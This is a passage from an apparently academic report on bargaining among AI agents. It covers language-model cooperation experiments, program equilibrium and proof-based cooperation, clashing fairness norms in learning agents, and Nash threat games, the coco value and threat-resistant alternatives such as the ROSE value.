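The baseline may also exaggerate how badly models would do when talks fail between parties that expect to meet again. In the public goods game, the models realized about 3 percent of the possible gains when they played once, but a third of them when they played repeatedly. The people in Amsterdam who had no institution on offer also played repeatedly, and they realized 25 percent with the lower return and 62 percent with the higher one. The return in the models' game was between the two, at 0.5. The models were also told to maximize their own points, which may matter because the people were free to care about each other's payoffs.

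### From one institution to rival protocols

In the running example, agents 1 and 2 must settle on one protocol, A or B, but each prefers a different one. These experiments mostly avoid that problem. In Amsterdam, the players had only one institution available and disagreed about who should have to join it. The language models made rival proposals, but they had a voting procedure that always selected one. If agents 1 and 2 used that procedure and each approved only its own protocol, the random tie-break would give each protocol an even chance. This is the lottery worth (2, 2), so accepting the procedure would solve most of the agents' problem. Tewolde and colleagues included the vote because they expected the models to have severe trouble coordinating if all the proposals remained available.

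The loser of the vote could still refuse. If protocol A were selected and the fallback were (0, 0), agent 2 would get 1 and the other agent 3 if agent 2 accepted, and both would get nothing if it refused. A self-interested agent would accept. The volunteers in Amsterdam often turned down offers of this kind, though they gave up much less by refusing than agent 2 would. Language models might be more willing to accept. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the reasons the models gave for their decisions, and a wish to avoid unequal payoffs almost never appeared. However, the reasons a model gives may not be what determines its choice, and developers could also build agents that insist on a particular idea of fairness.

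Only the bargaining experiments varied one party's fallback independently of the other's. In every game the language models played, all players got the same payoff if everybody defected, so the results can't show how an unequal fallback affects the division. Binmore and colleagues' result is more useful for this, but it may not hold for protocols, because a sum can be divided in many ways and there may be only a few protocols. Suppose agents 1 and 2 cannot use lotteries and agent 1 has an outside offer worth 1.5. Under deal-me-out, the offer should make no difference, because it is less than the 2 agent 1 could expect from an equal division. But agent 1 would now rather leave than accept protocol B, which pays it 1, so the only protocol both agents can accept is A, and agent 1 gets 3.

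The bargaining in *Honesty and Informal Agreements* (Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič, 2015) is closer to a choice of protocol. Two players negotiate over how each will act in a game they are about to play, with no material penalty for breaking the agreement. The players in the model are honest, but keeping their word lowers their utility when they are tempted to break it. The experiment compared four theories, two based on split-the-difference and two on deal-me-out. A version of deal-me-out that takes temptation into account clearly performed best. This gives some reason to expect that a modest outside option would also have little effect on agreements about how to act, at least when the players have intermediate agreements to choose from.

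## Programs that defect against code they do not recognise

The players in Dufwenberg and colleagues' model kept their agreements because they were honest. Parties that act through computer programs have another source of assurance, since one program can read another's code before it acts. In a program game, each party submits a program that receives the text of the other programs and then chooses that party's action in the base game. A developer can write both a protocol and a fallback into one program, which follows the protocol if the other code passes some test and the fallback otherwise.

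### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version in Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player always gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players who choose their actions directly both defect and get 1.

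Each player can submit the program "if the other program's text equals mine, cooperate; otherwise defect". McAfee (1984) and Howard (1988) each described a program that cooperates with itself, and Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) built a general theory on the idea. The program only compares the two texts, so it doesn't have to work out what the other program will do. By contrast, commitments that depend on the other side's action can be impossible to carry out. In an example from *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010), two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by 50 dollars, and no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements.

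If agent 2 submits the exact-copy program, agent 1 gets 2 by submitting the same text. If agent 1 submits any other text, agent 2's program defects and agent 1 gets at most 1. The same holds for agent 2, so neither can gain by changing its program alone. Tennenholtz calls such a pair a program equilibrium. Two programs that always defect also form an equilibrium, with payoffs (1, 1).

The exact-copy program does badly against cooperative programs that differ from it in any way:

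| Agent 1 submits | Agent 2 submits | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-copy program | The same text | (2, 2) |
| Exact-copy program | An exact-copy program with different text | (1, 1) |
| Exact-copy program | A program that always cooperates | (3, 0) |
| Exact-copy program | A program that always defects | (1, 1) |

An added comment or a renamed variable is enough to produce the outcome in the second row. Both developers wanted cooperation, and each wrote a program that would have cooperated with an exact copy of itself, but each program finds that the other's text differs from its own and defects. Each agent's payoff is 1 lower than if the programs had matched. Either developer could fix this by copying the other's text, but if both do so at once, they swap programs and the texts still differ, so they have to agree first on which text to use.

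### Recognising more than copies

A program can avoid this fragility by testing how the other program behaves instead of how it is written. Nakayama defined a program that recognises a class of similar "kin" programs as well as itself, but not members of another kin class. *Robust program equilibrium*, by Oesterheld (2018), has the programs simulate each other. *Loebian cooperation version 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a program that uses a proof checker to cooperate with any sufficiently similar implementation of the same algorithm, whatever its coding style.

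When programs choose their actions by searching for proofs about each other, their default actions can be a poor guide to the result. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied programs that search for a mathematical proof, up to a fixed length, of what the other program will do. A cautious program defects unless it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and a trusting one cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. If the limit on proof length is large enough, two cautious programs cooperate and two trusting programs defect. The cautious programs' cooperation is surprising because each needs a proof about a program that is itself waiting for a proof, and about 95 percent of some 100 computer science graduate students and faculty asked by Critch and colleagues expected them to defect. They cooperate because a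 short proof that they will do so would make them do so. By a bounded version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a proof system that can verify that a claim is self-fulfilling in this way can also prove the claim, and the programs find that proof. By the same reasoning, two trusting programs find a proof that they will defect. If the limit is too small, a program may miss the proof it needs. For example, a trusting program that can read only ten characters of proof will cooperate even with a program that always defects. Critch and colleagues conjecture that a cautious program would exploit a trusting one, but they have not proved it.

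Predicting the result therefore requires knowing what each program can establish about the other and what it does when it can establish nothing. A cautious program can cooperate with code its developer has never seen if it can prove that the code will cooperate. If the other code is too complex to analyse within the limit, the cautious program defects, even when the other program would have cooperated.

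### Many protocols and one fallback

Even if the programs recognise each other's code, their developers must still decide what the programs do when they match, and they can disagree about this even in the Prisoner's Dilemma. One possible text is "if the texts match, agent 1 cooperates half the time and agent 2 always cooperates; otherwise defect". (A single text can assign different actions because each program knows which agent it acts for.) The average payoffs are 2.5 for agent 1 and 1 for agent 2. Agent 2 gets no more than it would from mutual defection, but it can't do better by submitting a different program, so this is a program equilibrium too. If agent 1 instead cooperates three times in four, the payoffs are (2.25, 1.5). Similar texts favour agent 2.

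The outcomes these programs can sustain depend on how severely they can punish a deviator. A party's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1, since a player who faces a defector can always defect too. Tennenholtz proved that any combination of strategies that gives every party at least its minimax payoff can be played in a program equilibrium. His program contains the agreed strategy for each party and a punishment for each possible deviator. If all the texts match, everyone plays the agreed strategies. If one party submits something else, the other programs hold it to its minimax payoff, which is no more than it would have received by complying. In two-player games, no equilibrium can give a party less than its minimax payoff, because the party could secure that payoff by submitting a program that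 ignores the other one.

Economists call results of this type folk theorems. The best-known ones concern repeated games, where players cooperate because the others could punish defection in later rounds. In a program game, punishment can take effect in a single round because the programs read each other's code before acting.

Tennenholtz's programs can randomise, but only independently of each other, which rules out some agreements. Kalai and colleagues give the example of two players who can each fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2, and if both relinquish, each gets 0. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. When the players randomise independently, the best equal result is an average of 3.125 each, which they get when each fights with probability 5/8. A shared coin that selects one of them to fight would give each an average of 5.

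To make shared lotteries possible, Kalai and colleagues let each party submit a protocol, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the protocols are identical, a computer adds the two numbers and uses the fractional part of the sum to select the outcome. Neither party can bias the lottery if the other picks its number at random. If the protocols differ, both parties play their fallback actions. A party may also decline to commit and play the base game directly. Kalai and colleagues proved that in any finite two-player game, this arrangement can produce, in equilibrium, every lottery over outcomes that gives both parties at least their minimax payoffs. In the running example, each agent's minimax payoff is 0, so these lotteries include protocol A, protocol B and every lottery between them.

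Minimax punishment supports so many protocols because a party will accept any protocol that gives it more than the fallback would. A milder fallback rules some of them out. The table shows this for the efficient protocols of the running example, with the same fallback payoff for both agents:

| Fallback payoff for each agent | Agent 1's payoff under protocols both would accept | Joint loss if the programs do not match |
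|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 to 3 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |

The harshest fallback therefore supports the most protocols but gives no way to choose among them. It is also harsher than necessary, because lowering the fallback from the Pareto meet minimum of (1, 1) to (0, 0) adds no efficient protocol and doubles the loss when negotiation fails.

If agent 1 submits a program for protocol A and agent 2 submits one for protocol B, neither program finds the text it requires and both agents get 0. Such mismatches can occur in equilibrium. In one equilibrium, each agent submits the program for its favourite protocol with probability 3/4, so the programs match with probability only 3/8. Each agent then gets 0.75 on average, less than the 1 it would get if both used the other agent's favourite.

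Kalai and colleagues compare this problem to an estate agent's office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They find it hard to imagine the two doing so without communicating, but think it fairly likely if they can talk first, even if nothing they say is binding. Talking helps the parties coordinate, but they may still want different contracts. For a dispute over a single indivisible item, Kalai and colleagues suggest a contract under which each side submits a sealed 1 or 2. One party gets the item if the numbers match and the other gets it if they differ, so either can secure an even chance by choosing at random. But the contract takes effect only if both sign it, and a party that expects the other to give in has no reason to sign.

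### Protection and punishment

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program that defects against unfamiliar code protects its user and punishes the other side with the same action. In other games, protection and punishment can require different actions. Suppose each agent can also sabotage the interaction, which leaves both with −1 whatever the other does. Against a program that defects, sabotage hurts the other agent more, but defecting is still the better response because it yields 1 instead of −1.

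Punishment that also lowers the punisher's own payoff, such as sabotage, can support one-sided protocols that defection cannot. Suppose a program has agent 1 defect and agent 2 cooperate if the texts match, for payoffs of (3, 0). If the fallback is defection, agent 2 would refuse, because it can get at least 1 with a program that always defects. If the fallback is sabotage, agent 2 would get −1 with any other program, so it does better to accept 0.

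In equilibrium the punishment does not reduce either agent's payoff, because nobody deviates and no program carries it out. If the texts differ by accident, however, both programs sabotage and both agents get −1. Defecting makes sense even if it has no influence on what the other side submits, but sabotage makes sense only as a threat that changes the other side's choice, of the kind Nash analysed in 1953. The programs also act automatically, so nobody can spare a party that made an honest mistake, and a program that defects as soon as the texts differ prevents renegotiation.

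With more than two parties, a program may also punish the wrong one. Tennenholtz's program checks the other parties in a fixed order and punishes the first whose text differs from its own. If three agents who are not trying to cheat submit three slightly different versions, agent 1's program punishes agent 2, and the programs of agents 2 and 3 both punish agent 1.

The parties do not have to agree on any of these fallbacks. Kalai and colleagues let each party choose its fallback action alone. In Tennenholtz's scheme, programs with identical text contain the same fallback, but a program uses its fallback only when the texts differ. Each program then follows the fallback its own developer wrote. An agent that chose defection can therefore still end up at −1 if the other agent chose sabotage.

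### Learning agents with different fairness norms

Agents that learn by trial and error usually can't compare code, but they can have a similar problem. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) worry that two companies might separately train agents to be cooperative but give them incompatible ideas of what cooperation means. In one of their test games, the payoffs are (4, 1) if both agents choose option B, (2, 2) if both choose option S and (0, 0) if they choose differently. Three reasonable norms lead to different outcomes in this game. Option B has the largest total, option S is best for the worse-off agent, and a coin toss between them, which gives (3, 1.5) on average, is the Nash solution for a fallback of (0, 0).

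The researchers used four games, each played over many rounds. Two of them, the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game of collecting coins, have one obvious way to cooperate. The other two are the game with options B and S and a new coin game in which the agents may disagree about what is fair. In the new game, two agents move around a grid and can collect "cooperation coins" only together, and one agent gains more from these than the other. Each agent can also collect "disagreement coins" of its own colour by itself. The total reward is highest when both agents always go for the cooperation coins. An inequity-averse norm, which also penalises unequal rewards, lets the agent that gains less take some of its own coins in compensation.

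Stastny and colleagues trained some agents with a form of tit-for-tat. Each agent learned one policy for cooperating according to its norm and another for punishing the other agent by keeping its reward as low as possible. When it detected a deviation, it switched to the punishment policy for a while. They trained other agents with LOLA, which accounts for how one agent's learning affects the other's. In the two games with one obvious way to cooperate, agents trained separately usually cooperated when they met. In the other two games, they did slightly worse when they had the same norm and much worse when their norms differed.

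The tit-for-tat agents failed in two ways. In the game with options B and S, they did not treat the other norm as a deviation and had no way to respond to it. In the new coin game, agents sometimes mistook behaviour that followed the other norm for defection and punished it. If the punishment is fully effective, neither agent collects coins and both get 0.

The table gives scores for tit-for-tat agents in the new coin game, where 0 means that cooperation failed completely and 1 is the best possible result by one of the two norms:

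| First agent accepts | Second agent accepts total reward | Second agent accepts inequity aversion | Second agent accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Different norms led to a collapse in one arrangement, with a score of 0.12, but the score was 0.92 when the agents swapped norms. This may be because one agent gains more from the cooperation coins. If each agent follows the norm that favours itself, one claims compensation that the other refuses to give. If each follows the norm that favours the other, they have no such dispute. The loss from a clash of norms would then depend on which agent holds which norm.

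In the arrangement that collapsed, having one agent accept both norms was enough to avoid most of the loss. Such an agent first checked whether the other agent was following another norm on its own list. If so, it picked again from the list at random instead of punishing. The score rose from 0.12 to 0.69 when only the second agent accepted both norms, and to 0.91 when the first agent did or when both did.

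The evidence is early and comes from simple games. The agents used small neural networks, knew each other's rewards and had only two norms, both specified by the researchers. In the game with options B and S, the researchers discarded training runs in which agents that were trained to maximise the total learned the equal outcome instead. Tewolde and colleagues' later experiment with language models did not test what happens when agents persist with different norms, because a vote settled which proposal they considered.

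Flexibility also makes an agent exploitable. If it accepts both norms and the other agent accepts only one, it ends up following the other agent's norm. Stastny and colleagues show that this trade-off is hard to avoid. Suppose both norms are equilibria in the game with options B and S, and each agent insists on the norm that favours it. Agent 1 then can't average more than 2 per round, its payoff under agent 2's norm, because otherwise it would gain by deviating from that norm, which would then not be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, agent 2 can't average more than 1. Two unexploitable agents that insist on different norms can therefore reach (2, 1) at best, and they may get much less if they punish each other. An agent that reliably does better than this must sometimes give way, which gives other developers a reason to build agents that never do. If both developers build such agents,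 the punishment continues.

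## Threats fixed in advance: Nash's game of 1953

Punishing the other side usually hurts the punisher too, so an agent has little reason to do it once talks have failed. But an agent may gain by committing to a punishment before the talks, because the other side may then accept worse terms to avoid it. Nash's 1950 theory left this out because it took the fallback as given. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to bargainers who choose their own fallback actions.

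### How the game works

Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, summarise the game in two stages. First, each agent independently commits to a threat, which is the action (or lottery over actions) it will take if there is no agreement. The two threats determine the disagreement point d. Second, the agents receive the payoffs of the Nash bargaining solution relative to d. Neither agent needs the other's consent to its threat, so they never have to agree on the fallback.

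In the running example, mutual defection pays (0, 0) and leads to an agreement worth (2, 2). Suppose agent 1 can commit to an action that costs itself 1 and agent 2 costs 3. The disagreement point moves to (−1, −3), and agent 1's payoff in the agreement becomes

u1 = (4 + (−1) − (−3))/2 = 3.

Agent 2 gets the remaining 1, so the agents adopt protocol A instead of tossing a coin. Agent 1 gains 1 by threatening an action that would only have lowered its own payoff if carried out.

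Nash also modelled the negotiation itself, which helps explain why agent 2 gives way. Each agent demands a payoff. If the two demands are compatible, both agents get what they asked for, and otherwise they carry out their threats. When the agents know exactly what is available, many pairs of demands are equilibria, so Nash added a little uncertainty and let it shrink to nothing. Let h be the probability that demands x1 and x2 are compatible. Agent 1 then expects

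d1 + (x1 − d1)h.

A higher demand makes an agreement worth more to agent 1 but lowers its probability, h. If h depends only on the total x1 + x2, agent 1's best demand satisfies x1 − d1 = −h/h′, where h′ is the rate at which h changes as the total rises. Agent 2's best demand satisfies the same condition with x2 − d2 on the left, so both agents have the same amount to lose if they fail to agree. If the payoffs without agreement are d = (−1, −3), an agreement on (2, 2) would give agent 2 5 to lose and agent 1 3, which makes agent 2 more anxious to settle. At (3, 1), each has 4 to lose.

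Since agent 1's payoff in the agreement is 2 + (d1 − d2)/2, it should choose the threat that maximizes d1 − d2, even if that lowers d1. If agent 1 cared only about its payoff after a failure, it would defect and get 0. The harmful action gives it −1 but raises the difference from 0 to 2. Agent 2 wants to minimize this difference, so in the first stage one agent's gain is always the other's loss. Nash showed that this contest has an equilibrium and that all its equilibria lead to the same final payoffs, whereas Tennenholtz's programs could sustain a wide range of divisions.

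Now suppose agent 2 has a matching threat, which costs itself 1 and agent 1 costs 3, and that the harms add up if both agents carry out their threats:

| Who threatens | Disagreement point | Expected agreement | Joint loss if talks fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | (2, 2) | 4 |
| Agent 1 | (−1, −3) | (3, 1) | 8 |
| Agent 2 | (−3, −1) | (1, 3) | 8 |
| Both | (−4, −4) | (2, 2) | 12 |

Each agent does better by threatening, whatever the other does. When both threaten, the agreement returns to (2, 2), but they now lose 12 instead of 4 if negotiation fails.

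### When the talks may fail

In Nash's solution the agents always reach an agreement, so nobody carries out a threat. Real talks can break down because of a misunderstanding or a software error. Suppose again that only agent 1 can threaten, and that the talks fail with probability p whatever it threatens. Without the threat, agent 1 can expect

2(1 − p) + 0p = 2 − 2p.

With the threat, it can expect

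3(1 − p) − 1p = 3 − 4p.

The threat therefore changes agent 1's expected payoff by 1 − 2p, which is positive only when p is below 1/2. If the talks fail one time in ten, agent 1 gets 2.6 on average instead of 1.8, while agent 2 gets 0.6 instead of 1.8. The joint loss from a failure doubles, from 4 − 0 = 4 to 4 − (−4) = 8, but most of the additional loss falls on agent 2, so the threat can benefit agent 1 even when the talks fail almost half the time.

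More generally, suppose a threat would cost the agent that makes it a and the other agent b. If the agreement stays within the available range, the threat raises the first agent's payoff in the agreement by (b − a)/2, and it pays when

p < (b − a)/(b + a).

A threat that costs both agents the same never pays. One that costs its maker nothing pays unless the talks are certain to fail.

These limits assume that the threat does not make failure more likely. If the talks would always succeed without the threat, agent 1 gets 2 by not threatening and 3 − 4q by threatening, where q is the probability that the threat causes a failure. Agent 1 then does better by threatening only if q is below 1/4. This risk could matter with people, because the volunteers in Amsterdam often rejected institutions that left one player out.

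If both agents can threaten, the risk of failure puts them in a Prisoner's Dilemma. When p is one in ten, each gets 1.4 on average if both threaten and 1.8 if neither does, but if only one drops its threat, that agent gets 0.6. Surrogate goals are a proposal for redirecting threats towards something whose loss does little real harm. They are meant to make such failures less harmful without changing the division.

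### Binding oneself to a threat

Once the talks have failed, agent 1 gets 0 by defecting and −1 by carrying out its threat, so it would defect. If agent 2 foresees this, it can ignore the threat and insist on (2, 2). In a 1959 lecture, reprinted as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Ellsberg (1968) described this as an implausibility built into threats, which are usually harmful to the threatener or irrational to carry out. The threatener has to make the threat plausible enough, which may require less than certainty. If both agents think agent 1 has an even chance of carrying out its threat, the disagreement point averages (−0.5, −1.5) and the agreement becomes (2.5, 1.5).

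Nash avoided the problem by assuming that the bargainers could make an enforceable agreement. His game also needs something that holds each of them to its threat. Myerson writes in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that cooperative game theory had generally assumed such problems away. Harsanyi and Selten later credited the economist Thomas Schelling with first pointing out, in 1960, how much depends on whether the parties can make firm commitments. Programs that read each other's code can supply this enforcement, since agent 2 can find the threat in agent 1's program before the talks.

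Reputation may also partly replace a binding commitment to threats when the parties deal with each other repeatedly. In Abreu and Pearce's model, two agents play a base game in every period while they bargain, and they can at any time sign an enforceable contract covering all later periods. Each agent has a small chance of being a stubborn type that follows a fixed plan, and an ordinary agent can imitate such a type. Abreu and Pearce proved that, as this chance approaches zero, an agent can guarantee itself almost its payoff from Nash's game by always demanding that payoff and, until the other side gives in, carrying out its optimal threat from that game.

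In the running example, agent 1 would demand 3 and keep imposing the payoffs (−1, −3) until agent 2 accepted. Unlike in Nash's game, agent 1 has a reason to continue, because stopping would reveal that it isn't stubborn. The harm also occurs during the talks, like the lost income in a strike, so a threat can leave the agents worse off even if they eventually agree. In a later paper, *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) conclude that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in this repeated setting than in Nash's original game.

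The result depends on the contracts, because an agent offered one knows exactly what it will get by accepting. If the agents cannot sign contracts, what they get depends on how each expects the other to behave in later periods, and a wide range of outcomes is possible again.

### The coco value

In the running example, the available protocols limit how much agent 1 can extract. If agent 1's threat reduced agent 2's payoff by five units instead of three, the formula would give agent 1 a payoff of 4. No protocol gives agent 1 more than 3, so the agents would still adopt protocol A and agent 2 would still get 1. If the agents can also pay each other, agent 2 can hand over its remaining unit, and the agreement becomes (4, 0). Side payments therefore remove the floor that the Pareto meet minimum gave agent 2.

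For two parties that can make such payments, Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, give a formula for the outcome, which they call the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value. Let A and B be the tables of the two agents' payoffs for every combination of actions. The formula is

coco value = maxmax((A + B)/2, (A + B)/2) + minmax((A − B)/2, (B − A)/2).

In the first part, the agents choose the actions that maximize their total payoff and credit each agent with half of it. The second part uses a hypothetical contest in which each agent tries to outdo the other by as much as possible, and the weaker agent pays the stronger one half the difference in their contest payoffs. If M is the largest total and v is the difference in payoffs that agent 1 can secure in the contest, agent 1 gets (M + v)/2 and agent 2 gets (M − v)/2. In the running example, M is 4 and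 agent 1's original threat makes v equal to 2, which again gives (3, 1).

A shorter paper, Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, illustrates the formula with two hot-dog vendors. Each can sell at an airport with 80 customers or a beach with 200. Vendor 1 earns $3 per customer and vendor 2 earns $1, and they share the customers equally if they choose the same place. Their profits in dollars are:

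| | Vendor 2 at the airport | Vendor 2 at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor 1 at the airport | (120, 40) | (240, 200) |
| Vendor 1 at the beach | (600, 80) | (300, 100) |

Without an agreement, both vendors go to the beach and earn 400 in total. They could earn 680 if vendor 2 went to the airport, so the cooperative part is worth 340 to each. In the contest, the best choice for both is again the beach, where vendor 1 earns 200 more than vendor 2. Adding half of that difference to vendor 1's 340 and subtracting it from vendor 2's gives the coco value, (440, 240). To reach it, vendor 1 works the beach, earns 600 and pays vendor 2 160. Without side payments, the Nash solution for the same threats is an even lottery between the two arrangements that separate the vendors, which is worth (420, 140), less for both than the coco value.

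Several earlier theories of bargaining and arbitration, including Nash's, lead to this same value when side payments are possible. With side payments, one agent can always give up a dollar to give the other a dollar, and all these theories then divide the gains over any given threats equally. Kalai and Kalai also show that the coco value is the only rule that meets five conditions:

- The agents obtain the largest possible total.
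- If one agent's payoff is larger than the other's for every combination of actions, that agent gets more.
- Adding a fixed amount to an agent's payoffs everywhere adds the same amount to its value.
- Adding an action that is equivalent to a lottery over existing actions changes nothing.
- Giving an agent an additional action never lowers its value.

Kalai and Kalai intend the coco value mainly as a guide for an arbitrator, or for parties settling a dispute themselves, not as a description of how people bargain. They note that games with contracts and voluntary commitments have many equilibria, and that the coco value could be a natural one to recommend. It requires binding agreements and parties that care only about how much money they get on average. The formula covers only two parties, because the value of the contest is defined only for two.

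### Paying to avoid harm

In the hot-dog example, each vendor's threat is to do what it would have done anyway. Other threats serve only to hurt the other side, and Diffractor (2022), in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, objects that the coco value rewards agents for inventing them. Suppose an agent acquires an option it doesn't care about using, but the other agent would pay $1,000 to avoid it. In the contest, the option can raise the difference between their payoffs by $1,000. The holder's value therefore rises by $500, at the other agent's expense.

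An agent would then be willing to spend up to $500 to develop a harm it never expects to inflict. If both agents develop equal harms, the payments cancel out, but both agents have still spent the money and made any breakdown more destructive. The incentive also exists with more than two parties. In the extension that Diffractor discusses, an agent's payoff depends on how well every possible coalition would do in a contest against everyone else. A harmful option improves the result of each coalition its holder could join.

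Diffractor rejects the fifth condition, that an additional action never lowers an agent's value. His counterexample is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If one car had no steering wheel, the other driver would sensibly swerve. If the first driver could steer, the other would demand that they take turns, so the additional option would leave the first driver worse off.

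The same argument applies to agent 1. If the harmful action were its only option without an agreement, agent 2 might reasonably accept (3, 1), since the alternative really would be (−1, −3). If agent 1 could also defect harmlessly, the fifth condition would still guarantee it at least 3, although it could now avoid the harm and benefit by doing so. Diffractor would make this concession to a party that had no alternative, but not to one that chose to be dangerous.

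The condition does have a reasonable purpose. Kalai and Kalai argue that an arbitrator should reward parties for revealing more options, or at least not punish them, because additional options can increase the total to be shared. If vendor 2 expected to lose by mentioning the airport, it might not mention it. But the condition applies just as much to options that only do harm.

Diffractor also objects that an agent chooses such a threat only because it expects the other side to give in. He argues that if talks sometimes failed, the agent would wish it had committed to something else. This is true after a failure if carrying out the threat hurts the agent, but agent 1 would regret its policy overall only if talks failed more than half the time. In the $1,000 example, using the option costs the holder nothing, so even frequent failures would give it no reason to choose differently. Diffractor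 would prefer a fallback in which each side does what is best for itself given what the other does. This is one of several alternatives that discount threats, and he regards the problem as open.

A commenter on the post defended the coco value using updateless and functional decision theory, which evaluate an agent's whole policy instead of each action at the moment it is taken. An agent can choose a policy of driving straight ahead if bargaining breaks down. If that policy makes the other driver give way, the agent does better, so it may rationally commit to the threat even if it still has a steering wheel and could swerve.

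This answers the objection that only an irrational agent would make such threats, but agent 2 can choose a policy too. If agent 2 is committed to refusing any agreement that gives it less than 2, agent 1 gains nothing by threatening and loses 1 if it has to carry out the threat. Whether the threat is rational therefore depends on how each agent's policy responds to the other's, and the decision theory alone doesn't determine which of them gives way. Another suggestion in the comments was to set the disagreement point at the actual outcome when bargaining fails. But when parties avoid a conflict, nobody observes what its outcome would have been, so the estimate would have to come from cases where bargaining did fail.

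### Worse than no negotiation

A party that accepts an agreement under threat gets more than it would if the other side carried out the threat, but it may still get less than it had before. Treutlein shows that when the threat point is used as the disagreement point d, the Nash solution can give a party less than it would get in an equilibrium of the base game.

Suppose instead that the agents in the running example would get (1.5, 1.5) in the equilibrium of the base game, and that agent 1 can again commit to an action that lowers its own payoff by 1 and agent 2's by 3. The disagreement point becomes (0.5, −1.5), and the agreement is once more (3, 1). Agent 2 accepts because 1 is better than −1.5. The agreement raises the total payoff from 3 to 4, but it is not a Pareto improvement on the base game, because agent 2 would have had 1.5 if nobody had made a threat or proposed a protocol.

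Staying away from the talks may not protect agent 2. If agent 1's commitment applies whenever there is no agreement, refusing to negotiate triggers the threat just as a breakdown would. To avoid this, agent 2 would need to make its refusal known before agent 1 commits, or be out of agent 1's reach.

Treutlein thinks coercion should not matter between the distant agents he studies, because none of them makes an explicit threat. But he leaves open whether it could matter indirectly. If the agents choose a compromise by working out how a negotiation between them would end, the threats they could have made might affect which compromise they choose.

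## Fallbacks designed to give threats no weight

Under both Nash's theory and the coco value, agents can gain by committing to fallbacks whose only purpose is to hurt the other side. One remedy is to count only fallbacks that the agents would carry out anyway. Another is to divide by a formula that ignores the power to destroy. An agent can also refuse unfair demands just often enough to make them unprofitable.

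### A fallback that each side would carry out

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, Diffractor suggests using an equilibrium as the fallback, so that each side's action is its best response to the other's if the talks fail. In the running example, this rules out agent 1's threat, because agent 1 would not want to carry it out. The fallback is then mutual defection, so the agreement is (2, 2) instead of (3, 1), and failure lowers the agents' total payoff by 4 instead of 8.

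Under this rule, the hot-dog vendors' division is still (440, 240), as under the coco value, because their fallback, in which both go to the beach, was already an equilibrium.

Diffractor prefers correlated equilibria to ordinary ones. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared random signal recommends an action to each agent, and neither gains by ignoring its recommendation. He argues that agents that can carry out a joint plan after an agreement could plausibly carry one out after a failure too. Correlated equilibria also make the set of possible fallbacks easier to analyse, because a lottery between two of them is a correlated equilibrium. A computer can find a correlated equilibrium quickly, whereas ordinary equilibria can be very hard to compute. The argument about joint plans seems weaker than these technical advantages, because agents that have just failed to agree would still have to follow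 the same signal.

He concedes two big problems. The first is that there are usually many correlated equilibria. Suppose that after talks fail, agents 1 and 2 each pick protocol A or B on their own, and both get 0 unless their picks match. Both picking A is an equilibrium, both picking B is another, and following a shared coin flip is a third. Agent 1 prefers A, so if the fallback is A, it already has its best outcome and won't agree to anything else. The agents would therefore disagree about which equilibrium to use as the fallback, just as they disagreed about which protocol to adopt.

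The other problem arises with more than two agents. The coco value is extended to larger groups using Shapley values, which give each agent the average amount it adds when the agents join a coalition in random order. Calculating these requires a value for every coalition, and that value depends on what the agents outside the coalition do. Those agents might act as one bloc or independently, and either way there are many equilibria to choose from.

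Harm that costs nothing to inflict is also hard to classify. If an agent doesn't care whether it uses an option that the other agent would pay $1,000 to avoid, using it and leaving it alone are both best responses, so some equilibria include the harm and others don't. The harm would drop out of the fallback if using the option cost the agent a cent, but it would count in full and shift the agreement by about $500 if using the option gained the agent a cent. A developer could therefore make a threat count by building an agent that slightly enjoys carrying it out. A commenter on the post raised this incentive to change one's preferences before bargaining, but did not think it a very strong objection, because nothing in the scheme encourages agents to report their preferences honestly.

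The rule of dividing the gains from (0, 0) protects agent 2 only if agent 1 also accepts it or expects agent 2 to hold out. If agent 2 insists on the rule after agent 1 has committed to the harmful action, agent 2 must either give in and get 1 or let the talks fail and get −3.

### The ROSE value

Later in 2022, Diffractor proposed the ROSE value (random-order surplus extraction), a formula that avoids the sudden jump of $500. Like the coco value, it assumes that the agents can pay each other.

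In the simplest case, agent 2 has several actions and agent 1 can only pay. Without a payment, agent 2 would choose its favourite action, which is worth m to it. Agent 1 offers just enough to make agent 2 choose the action with the largest total payoff, M. Agent 2 ends up with m (plus a cent to break the tie) and agent 1 with M − m. If agent 2 would gain a cent by doing $1,000 of harm, agent 1 pays it about a cent not to.

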